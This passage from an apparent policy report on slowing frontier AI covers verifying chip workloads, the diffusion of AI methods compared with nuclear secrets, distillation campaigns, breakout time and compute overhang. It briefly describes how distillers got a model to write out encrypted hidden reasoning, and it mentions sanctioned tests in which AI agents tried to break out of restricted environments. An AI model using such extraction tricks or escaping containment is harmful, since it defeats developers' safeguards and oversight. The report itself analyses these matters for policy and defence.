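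Showing what a chip is doing is harder. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip, recorded 23.4 hours of current, and fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work (idling and answering prompts), so that anything different would raise an alarm. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of undeclared training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

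That is a strong result for a small experiment, but it may not scale easily. One false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip would mean about 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips, though a rate based on a single alarm is very imprecise. The model Kimpson used had 168 million parameters, while frontier models are far larger and train on thousands of chips. The recordings of permitted work must also be complete. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

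Another approach checks what enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device on every external link that records hashes, short fingerprints of the data that do not reveal its content. A verifier could later rerun some of the work on separate chips and see whether the fingerprints match. The design covers answers sent to customers but does not include the rerunning. Recording what the chips send one another would take more devices inside the building.

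Engineers are starting to combine these methods. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo says it is building a pilot of network recording and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo makes this equipment, so it has an incentive to be optimistic, and it reports no results from the pilot yet. The start-up Lucid Computing runs test racks that a government-funded team tries to break, and the team publishes both its failures and its successes.

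Amodo wants companies to be able to prove that some chips only run finished models, or that a model in use is a particular one that has passed its tests. Such proofs would help enforce some of the limits proposed for the United States. For instance, an auditor enforcing a nine-month delay before new models can be used for AI research needs to know which model the researchers are using.

Chips with built-in limits would enforce a rule as well as check compliance with it. One design would make a chip stop working unless it regularly received permission to keep running. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues favour such limits but concede that methods requiring hardware changes are among the least ready.

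None of these methods shows what researchers are thinking about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes reviewing training data for forbidden techniques, but acknowledges that checks on chips cover only monitored chips, so research done elsewhere would go undetected. The checks would still be useful, because most plausible schemes would monitor all the largest data centres, where new methods have the greatest effect.

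### Auditors at home and rivals abroad

A government can check companies on its own territory much more easily than companies abroad. It can photograph a data centre abroad, but at home it can also obtain electricity records, building permits and sales records, and send auditors inside if the law allows, all without another state's consent. The risk to trade secrets is also smaller, because its own courts can punish an auditor who leaks them. The trade-off that Vaynman and Volpe describe between detecting violations and exposing secrets is therefore milder, though it still exists.

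AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), another guest commentary, proposes putting auditors inside frontier companies with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. The auditors would start with the jobs using the most compute and check whether any were forbidden research. According to the commentary, this needs no new technology, and a government could introduce it quickly at home after a political shock.

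The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The nearest equivalent in AI is the employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators in September, which depends on the companies' goodwill. Even with full access, evaluators would still find it hard to tell safety research from work that makes models stronger.

The commentary is less convincing about inspectors from rival states. It proposes placing American and Chinese auditors in each other's laboratories, and argues that they would learn little that spies cannot already steal. But an auditor who can read all of a company's code and messages learns far more than a spy who steals part of them. A government worried about theft could also improve security instead of admitting inspectors.

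A country that slows alone could make its restraint visible by publishing its auditors' findings or inviting foreign experts to check one limit, as Gorbachev's government did with the seismometers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. That work could begin before either government agreed to slow down.

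Watching the rival is still the bigger problem. Suppose a rival's best released model matches what the leader's best internal model could do nine months ago, and both sides advance at the same speed. The lead is nine months if the rival releases each model as soon as it is finished, but only six if it first keeps each model to itself for three months. A leader that stopped for seven months would still be ahead in the first case but behind in the second, and it could not tell from released models which case it was in. It could still slow down, but it would have to plan on a six-month lead unless its intelligence services could show that the rival was not withholding finished models.

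## How fast AI methods and models spread, compared with nuclear secrets

A country that holds back its own AI developers has less time before foreign developers catch up if those rivals can quickly learn what its developers know. The nuclear powers had the same worry about bomb designs and tried to keep them secret, but the secrets leaked badly. Few other countries built bombs even so, because they still needed the uranium or plutonium.

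### Nuclear secrets and bomb material

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secrets called restricted data, which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing bomb material and using that material to generate power, unless the government had cleared it for release. Other government information usually becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Restricted data was secret from the moment anyone worked it out, even a private citizen in a public library, so lawyers came to call it "born secret". The Act also ended most American nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

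The worst nuclear leaks had already happened. Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. In June 1945, six weeks before the Americans first tested the plutonium bomb, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, had separately passed on the bomb's central idea.

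Even with that description, the Soviet Union needed another four years. It had little uranium and had to open mines in occupied Germany and Czechoslovakia, and its first plutonium-producing reactor started only in June 1948. The bomb it tested in August 1949 closely copied the American one. Historians commonly credit the spies with saving a year or two.

In 1979 the government tried to enforce the secrecy rule against The Progressive, a small political monthly in Wisconsin that planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article in March. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur that revealed much the same information. The government dropped its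 case, and The Progressive published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the government could suppress an idea that a citizen had worked out alone.

No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb using the article. An American experiment in the 1960s had already suggested that keeping a bomb's design secret offers little protection. The weapons laboratory at Livermore in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within about three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts found credible, though they had no plutonium to build it with.

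Libya bought bomb drawings and centrifuge parts from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it never got an enrichment plant working. It gave up in 2003 after American and European officials intercepted a ship carrying more parts. Klyman and Piliero point out that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are relatively easy to notice when they cross a border. They see AI chips as the nearest equivalent to bomb material, because ideas alone are not enough to train a model.

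### Papers, people and stolen files

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes Chinese AI companies as "drafting" behind American ones, the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind. AI developers can draft in several ways, some of them legal.

The oldest way AI methods spread is through published papers. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it within a year. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the training method for its R1 reasoning model, four months after OpenAI had shown a reasoning model without explaining how it was made. Readers of a paper still have to find the data and compute to use its method, so they take months to benefit. The leading American developers now reveal little about how they train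 their best models, but a company can't withdraw what it has already published. If the US government tried to censor AI papers, it would probably meet the same constitutional objections as it did in the Progressive case.

Researchers who change employers take knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory in July 2025, and Yao Shunyu, another former OpenAI researcher, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent that December. When the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo left Britain's atomic laboratory for the Soviet Union in 1950, two governments investigated what he might have given away, whereas a comparable move in AI is an ordinary change of job. Trade secret law forbids taking documents but does not stop people from using their experience, and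 California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

Followers also save money by waiting. Frontier developers pay a premium for the newest training data and for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks on which a model practises and is scored. Suppliers often sell the same material to more buyers at a much lower price some months later, according to ChinaTalk.

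Theft can spread anything stored in a file. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying documents about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account over about a year. Google did not notice until months after he stopped. Stealing a model's weights would be worse, because the thief would have the finished model without having to train it. Better security can slow theft, but it also slows research somewhat.

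### Open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this in July 2026 with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte per parameter, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive and downloads in about six hours over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection.

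A developer cannot recall a model's weights once copies have spread. Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later a copy appeared on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people went on sharing them. South Africa, by contrast, could give up its nuclear weapons by dismantling its six bombs.

Publishing a model also ends the developer's control over how people use it. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer in June because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. It can also ban users or fix a weakness. None of this works on a copy that somebody runs at home. Klyman and Piliero note that users can easily and cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further on other data.

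Users of open weights still need hardware. Just loading Kimi K3 would fill the memory of about 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which is too much for most individuals but not for a medium-sized company or a government. Once the weights are out, compute is the only remaining limit, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of open models has to act before release.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

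Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Developers routinely and legitimately use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but anyone who can buy answers from a competitor's model can do it too. It has no counterpart in the weapons cases, because the United States never sold foreigners access to a bomb that would have let them copy it.

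The best evidence of distillation across borders comes from Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers together made more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They reached Claude through middlemen who resell access, and one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign by MiniMax, one of the three developers, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

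A fuller account followed in September in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
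| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total, though Anthropic may also have become better at spotting the traffic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026), the company told two senators in June that Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. That period overlaps with the September count, so the two figures cannot be added.

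Most of these developers wanted Claude's reasoning, the working that a model does before it answers, because a student model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. Alibaba asked Claude to write out its reasoning in full, and Anthropic says that Alibaba trained three generations of its Qwen models on the results. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work, and kept some of the exchanges for training. This also leaked information to Anthropic, an American company. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was linked to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu, believing he was using Moonshot's Kimi.

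Anthropic produced all these counts and judged for itself who was behind each account. It also has an interest in the matter, because it wants tighter controls on chip exports and was preparing to sell shares. Some outside support comes from OpenAI, which told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek staff had found ways round its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, quotes Tian Feng, who calls distillation a common industry technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to protect a monopoly. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic's September report also accused.

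Tian is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't address the accusation about fake accounts. A better objection is that the number of exchanges measures the Chinese companies' effort rather than how much they gained. Nobody outside those companies knows how much weaker their models would be without Claude.

### How well the countermeasures work

The simplest defence is to find and ban the accounts. Anthropic looks for signs of reselling, asks suspicious customers to prove their identity, and runs classifiers, programs that flag requests designed to extract its models' reasoning. Bans alone did little to stop Alibaba, which lost one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and moved its traffic to another.

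Developers also hide their models' reasoning to make distillation harder. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning to users for this reason. Claude gives customers a summary of its reasoning and an encrypted record of the full version. The customer's software returns that record with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Distillers found that they could put the saved record into a new conversation and get Claude to write out its contents.

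Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the fix. The service now rejects a request if anything before the encrypted record has changed since Claude produced it. On the newest models, only the account that produced a record can use it, so distillers cannot move their collection to fresh accounts after a ban. The check covers every customer of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several slightly older models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, so older accounts can still edit what comes before the record.

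Anthropic says, in published statements reported by ChinaTalk, that early evidence suggests measures like these cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reports that its own testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies are describing their own products, and no outsider has confirmed their claims. If Anthropic's cut applied evenly to the 190 million exchanges in the September report, a 90% cut would leave 19 million, more than the whole February total, while a 99% cut would leave fewer than 2 million. Anthropic's researchers found that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

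Hiding a model's reasoning protects some abilities better than others. A mathematical answer may be a single number, which is of little use without the working. But when Claude writes software, the customer sees each file it edits and each test it runs, because most of this work happens on the customer's own machine. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers can train on those visible steps and check the code by running it. Coding is also the ability most useful for building the next model and for breaking into computers. Research has also shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

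One company's safeguards can also lead copiers to target another company's models. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model because its staff judged both to be less well protected. The law does little to prevent such copying so far. American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

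### How far behind the followers are

The usual way to measure a gap is to compare the dates when each side reached the same score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, on which every leading model since 2023 has been American.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a commentator's analysis, asked the same question about Kimi K3 just after its release. On the index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, the model looked almost level with the Americans. On Epoch AI's index it was some five months behind.

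| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Open and closed models | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Followers and the frontier, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| US government | Chinese and American models | About 8 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
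| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Agent tasks and short coding tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and they test the abilities that Chinese developers have worked hardest to copy. Kimi K3 did very well on Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, but that list had no cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics. The model still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems.

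These figures measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one now. A leader that is thinking of stopping needs to know how long the follower will take to match the leader's best model. These two times are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady rate.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored about 155.5 on Epoch AI's index in July, by scaling01's calculation. American models had passed that level about five months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored roughly 161. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year, and at that rate they would match Mythos Preview in December, about eight months after its announcement. A trend line fitted to all the leading Chinese models puts the gap at 11 months, with a range of about 9 to 14. The gap has not narrowed since. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September, and at the same rate Moonshot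 would match it in about May 2027, again some eight months after the American release. These estimates extrapolate from a few data points and assume that the follower keeps its pace when the leader stops, which ChinaTalk doubts.

Release dates probably understate the American lead, because American developers seem to hold finished models longer than Chinese developers do. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. If an American developer releases a model three months after finishing it and a Chinese developer does so after one month, a seven-month gap between releases means a nine-month gap between finished models. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead for this reason, based on some evidence that Chinese developers rush their releases. That correction is a personal estimate, and it would shrink if a Chinese developer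 started to hold models back too.

The Institute for Progress has tried to estimate how much of China's position in AI depends on copying. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, which on past trends should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation halves that lead. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the seven that Epoch AI measured, which gives the estimate some support, but the figure for distillation rests on a few experiments, such as those around DeepSeek's R1. ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit of following the leaders is a little larger than that of distillation alone, because it also includes papers, staff and cheap data.

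### Whether diffusion makes restraint pointless

One argument against slowing alone is that rivals will have the same abilities within months, so the country that holds back gives up its lead and prevents nothing. The measurements support only the first claim. Followers have stayed close since 2023, and no country could expect to keep a dangerous ability to itself for decades, as the nuclear powers did with the hydrogen bomb. The weapons cases therefore overstate how long one state's decision can shape what others have.

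A country that slows its own AI developers can still gain time, even though models spread quickly. If an open model typically appears four months after the closed one it matches, a developer that builds a system able to break into power grids should expect the public to have a similar one soon afterwards. Delaying the closed system by six months would probably delay the open one too, giving defenders longer to repair their software. The gain is limited to months, or perhaps a year, because followers could eventually build such a system without a leader to copy.

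Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House in 1969, made a similar argument about germ weapons. He warned that American work on them would show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States already had nuclear weapons and had little to gain from spreading that knowledge. By this reasoning, the faster know-how spreads, the stronger the case for not producing it.

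Meselson's argument is weaker for AI in one respect. If the United States stopped pursuing germ weapons, it could expect few others to pursue them with much success, although the Soviet Union did so in secret. Chinese AI companies have their own researchers and strong commercial reasons to continue. They would also start from models that are already public, which a slowdown would not withdraw.

### Whether secrecy could be restored

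A leader worried about fast copying might try to keep its methods secret, as the Manhattan Project did, and then slow down. Physicists tried something similar before the project began. In 1939 Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, urged his colleagues to stop publishing on fission. A team in Paris published anyway, but in 1940 American journals began withholding papers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be building a bomb. Katja Grace, in a study Hatz cites, judged Szilard's success limited or ambiguous at best.

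Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even with security as strict as that at Los Alamos, key AI ideas would leak about as fast as nuclear ones did, and rival teams would remain close behind. He is arguing against people who would put off safety research until just before powerful AI arrives and then do it during a secret lead. He thinks they would have very little time to do it.

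Ord is probably right that ideas are hard to keep secret. The army fenced off Los Alamos and censored its staff's letters, yet Fuchs and Hall still leaked the central design. AI companies have no such powers over their employees, who go home every evening and can resign. But the Soviet bomb still came four years after the American one, which shows that a leaked idea need not let rivals catch up quickly if they lack something else they need. A shortage of chips may slow rivals in AI in a similar way.

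Model weights may also be easier to keep secret than methods, because a person can remember a method but has to copy weights out as a very large file. Since 2025, Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If a thief could smuggle out 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed, stealing a model the size of Kimi K3 would take 280 days, and the model would be out of date by then. An insider might find a quicker way, such as carrying out a disk, so the company also needs ordinary physical security.

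Neither measure stops distillation while a company sells its best model to the public. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not offered to the general public. That is the strongest sign that withholding a model works, though withholding it also means losing most of the sales. A company could keep its newest model for a few vetted customers and sell the previous one, so that distillers would be learning from an older model.

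Secrecy can work against restraint. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose work Hatz also reviews, argue that it can badly damage how an organisation deliberates and destroy the trust that rivals need in order to cooperate. A laboratory that hid its methods from Chinese competitors would also hide them from outside safety researchers, unless it gave those researchers access under strict conditions. A government that slowed AI in secret would get no credit abroad, and its rivals might react to the silence, as Flyorov did.

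## Undoing restraint: rebuilding a weapon and restarting AI training

A leader that slows down and then sees a rival surge will want to speed up again. How quickly it can do so affects both the risk of slowing and how seriously rivals take its restraint. For weapons, the usual measure is breakout time, how long a state that has held back would need to produce a weapon once it decided to.

### Iran's breakout time

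Officials discussing Iran usually counted only the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, around 25 kilograms according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). That time depends on how much uranium a state has already enriched and on the number and quality of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Existing stocks matter a great deal because, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the work of reaching weapons grade.

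In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme. It could keep at most 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67%. Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the next year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives most of the estimates below. The 12-day figure comes from a Pentagon official whom Hansler quoted for CNN.

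| Date | Estimated time to make uranium for one bomb |
|---|---|
| Before an interim deal in 2013 | 2 to 3 months |
| Under the 2015 agreement | At least 12 months |
| March 2022 | As little as one week |
| February 2023 | About 12 days |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week |
| Since the American and Israeli air strikes of June 2025 | Unclear |

The 2015 agreement was meant to delay an Iranian bomb, not to make one impossible. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the issue for Barack Obama, said the year's delay would give other governments time to respond. Returning to the agreement would not have restored the full year, because Iran's engineers had learned to run better centrifuges in the meantime, and Iran could not give up that experience as it could its uranium.

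The estimates also leave out the work of turning uranium into a bomb. American officials thought in 2022 that this would take Iran about a year, though a general told Congress in 2023 that it would take several months. A state might also enrich uranium at a secret site, where outsiders could not tell when enrichment began.

### What South Africa kept

South Africa shut its enrichment plant in February 1990. That month de Klerk ordered the destruction of its six bombs and a partly built seventh, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, by September 1991 engineers had removed all the uranium, melted it down and sent it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation for storage. The government also destroyed about 12,000 documents. The reason given later was to stop any successor government from reconstructing the technology,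 according to South African History Online.

South Africa kept the uranium. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) estimated the stock at about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade material and another 55 kilograms enriched to 80%, all under international inspection. Each bomb had used 50 to 60 kilograms, so the weapons-grade material alone was enough for about six more. A later report cited by BusinessTech puts the remaining stock at roughly 220 kilograms, enough for about four bombs.

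With that uranium, South Africa could probably have built a new bomb in months. American officials estimated that Iran, which had never built a bomb, would need about a year for the steps after enrichment. South African engineers had built six, using a simple design that fires one piece of uranium into another. Destroying the documents would have slowed them down, but they still remembered much of the work.

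Without the uranium, rebuilding would have taken years. South Africa started up its enrichment plant in 1974 and did not have enough material for its first bomb until about 1979. Because it kept the uranium, taking the bombs apart added only months to its breakout time. Other safeguards mattered more. International inspectors would probably have noticed missing uranium, and the government that took office in 1994 did not want a bomb.

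### How a paused developer restarts

A paused AI developer has much less to rebuild. It keeps its chips, training data, code, model weights and any staff who don't leave for rivals. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It resumed training its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after its September pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

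OpenAI spent the pauses mainly on security and had no lost capacity to rebuild. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped its frontier models from running code in its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. It continued smaller training runs but delayed the largest. The company reported "great cost and delays", but it could have restarted much sooner if it had been willing to accept the old safeguards.

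A paused AI developer can resume work within days but may need several months to release a stronger model than it had before the pause. A large training run can take months, and the developer then has to refine and test the result. Similarly, a state with enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb still has to build it.

### Cheap insurance and a weak signal

Because AI training is easy to resume, a developer loses little by trying restraint. If it stops for three months and finds that a rival is catching up faster than expected, it loses about three months of progress and a few days for restarting. AI Futures Project uses this reasoning to argue that the United States can slow down without waiting for China, because it can speed up again if Chinese dominance looks imminent.

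The United States was slow to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after the moratorium of 1958–61 because it had let its preparations lapse. When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, the United States held an underground test two weeks later but no atmospheric test until April 1962. To win Senate approval of the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests, Kennedy promised to keep the country ready to resume them. A developer that pauses frontier AI training stays ready to restart without special preparations, because it uses the same chips and staff to serve customers and run smaller experiments.

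Being able to restart training protects the leader only if it notices a rival's surge in time, and the rival may be hiding its best model. The rival's chip stock also limits how fast it can go once it decides to race.

Because AI training is easy to restart, a company could also abandon restraint for poor reasons. A disappointing quarter or a competitor's new product could tempt it to restart before it had finished the safety work. It would face no physical obstacle, whereas a state that had destroyed its weapons would have to justify the expense of building them again.

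A pause that is easy to end is also a weak signal, because the developer gives up only some time and revenue. A rival government deciding whether to match the pause may suspect that the developer is waiting for new chips or is between training runs anyway.

When Anthropic announced a six-week pause in pretraining, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a pretence. A third pointed out that Anthropic had moved staff to safety work, which is harder to fake than a delay. Anthropic had also just listed on the stock market, so misleading the public about the delay could expose it to shareholder lawsuits.

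These are reasons to believe Anthropic, but they do not bind it. Even irreversible steps do not always convince a rival. After the United States destroyed its germ weapons, the heads of the Soviet programme still assumed it was hiding them. A foreign government that could not see inside an American company would have even less reason to trust a pause that the company could end the next day.

A reversible pause can still have lasting effects. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses and now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. Those improvements will remain when training resumes and would make the next model harder to steal.

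### How chips and methods pile up during a pause

While training stops, chips keep arriving and researchers may keep finding better methods. The result is an overhang, a build-up of chips and methods that allows a sudden jump when training resumes. Its size depends on three quantities:

**Growth in usable compute = (c × e)^(t/12)**

Here *c* is the factor by which the stock of chips grows in a year, *e* is the factor by which better methods increase what the same chips can achieve in a year, and *t* is the length of the pause in months. Usable compute means the stock of chips adjusted for these better methods.

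If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves 3-fold, usable compute grows 7.5-fold a year. Over a six-month pause, it grows by a factor of the square root of 7.5, or about 2.7. If research on methods also stops, *e* is 1 and only the stock of chips grows, so the factor is the square root of 2.5, or about 1.6.

The length of the pause matters most. If research continues, usable compute would grow by a factor of about 1.3 during a six-week pause, 7.5 during a one-year pause, and about 56 during a two-year pause.

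Both growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing about 2.3 times a year. When it later counted chips from all the major designers, it estimated growth of about 3.3 times a year. The assumed 2.5 may therefore be too low.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Their range ran from five months to 14 (about 5.3 to 1.8 times a year). The estimate covers progress up to 2023, mostly in pretraining, so it misses many of the later gains from teaching models to reason.

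| Chip growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Six-month pause, research continues | Six-month pause, research stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 3.3 | 3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 3.3 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

AI could push the figures higher by speeding up research. If it doubled the pace at which researchers found better methods, they would make two years' progress in one, and a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. With chips growing 2.5-fold a year, a six-month pause would then build up a factor of 4.7. Stopping research as well as training would then matter much more, though it would be harder to enforce.

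A factor of 2.7 is small compared with some jumps that developers have made without a pause. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, which was released less than three years earlier. But even a moderate increase could bring abilities that nobody predicted.

### The objection that pauses end in sudden jumps

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, called in an open letter for AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None did. Critics argued that a pause could make AI more dangerous, because computing power and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime and capabilities could jump when training resumed.

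They argue that researchers make models safe by testing each one, correcting its faults and applying the lessons to the next. This works best when each model is only a little stronger than the last. A pause would remove the models in between, so researchers would face a much stronger model whose faults they had never seen in a milder form.

Critics also doubted that governments would restrict chips, which have many other uses. The computing power that a given sum could buy had been doubling about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause. Governments could let developers use the extra computing power gradually by raising limits in stages. But the critics expected countries outside the pause to catch up, creating political pressure to lift the limits all at once. Meanwhile, safety researchers would have only old models to work with.

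One reply is that the developer in the six-month example would have had the same 2.7-fold increase in compute without a pause, and would already have used it. If it normally finished a model every three months, it would have taken two steps of about 1.65-fold each instead of one 2.7-fold step. The pause delays the stronger model by six months, or by less if the developer rushes to catch up. The danger comes from skipping the step in between, which a developer can avoid by training a smaller model first.

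Competition makes a careful return to training less likely, because a developer that has lost six months may want to go straight to the largest model it can train. Rules for ending a pause therefore matter as much as rules for starting one. Before anyone stops training, a government could set a cap that would rise in stages once training resumes.

Another reply is that a long pause would slow the growth in chips, because developers would order fewer if they did not expect to train profitable new models. A six-month pause would have little of this effect, because companies order chips and data centres well in advance. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had leapt ahead after a pause and found no clear example. That is mildly reassuring, though few technologies depend on something that grows as quickly as AI compute.

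A pause by one country or firm would also be shorter, which limits the danger. A ten-year pause would need a worldwide agreement, because a leader acting alone would lose its position long before then. AI Futures Project describes idle compute under such an agreement as "dry tinder" that could lead to a very fast acceleration if the agreement collapsed, but considers this less of a problem for a country acting alone.

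### Evidence since 2023

Some of the evidence strengthens the critics' case. They based their example on chips getting cheaper, with a doubling every two and a half years, or about 1.3 times a year. Companies have also spent far more on chips, so the total stock has grown much faster. Six months of growth would be a factor of about 1.15 at the older rate, compared with 1.8 at Epoch AI's later estimate for the whole stock.

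OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were the first real tests of stopping and restarting frontier training, but they provide little evidence about overhang. At the rates in the main example, an 11-day pause builds up only about 6% more usable compute, too little to distinguish from ordinary progress. A six-month pause might have a detectable effect.

The pauses offer more direct evidence on whether safety work stalls without new models. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found software flaws that the company had not known about (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), and OpenAI fixed them before resuming training. A pause can therefore speed up some safety work, particularly on security. It may do less for researchers trying to predict how a much stronger model will behave,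 because they cannot test a model that does not yet exist.

The restart in August was also gradual. OpenAI used smaller training runs to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards before starting the largest one. Replies to the overhang objection recommend this kind of return. But OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful after a serious incident, and it had been held up for weeks rather than months.

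### Making a slowdown harder to reverse

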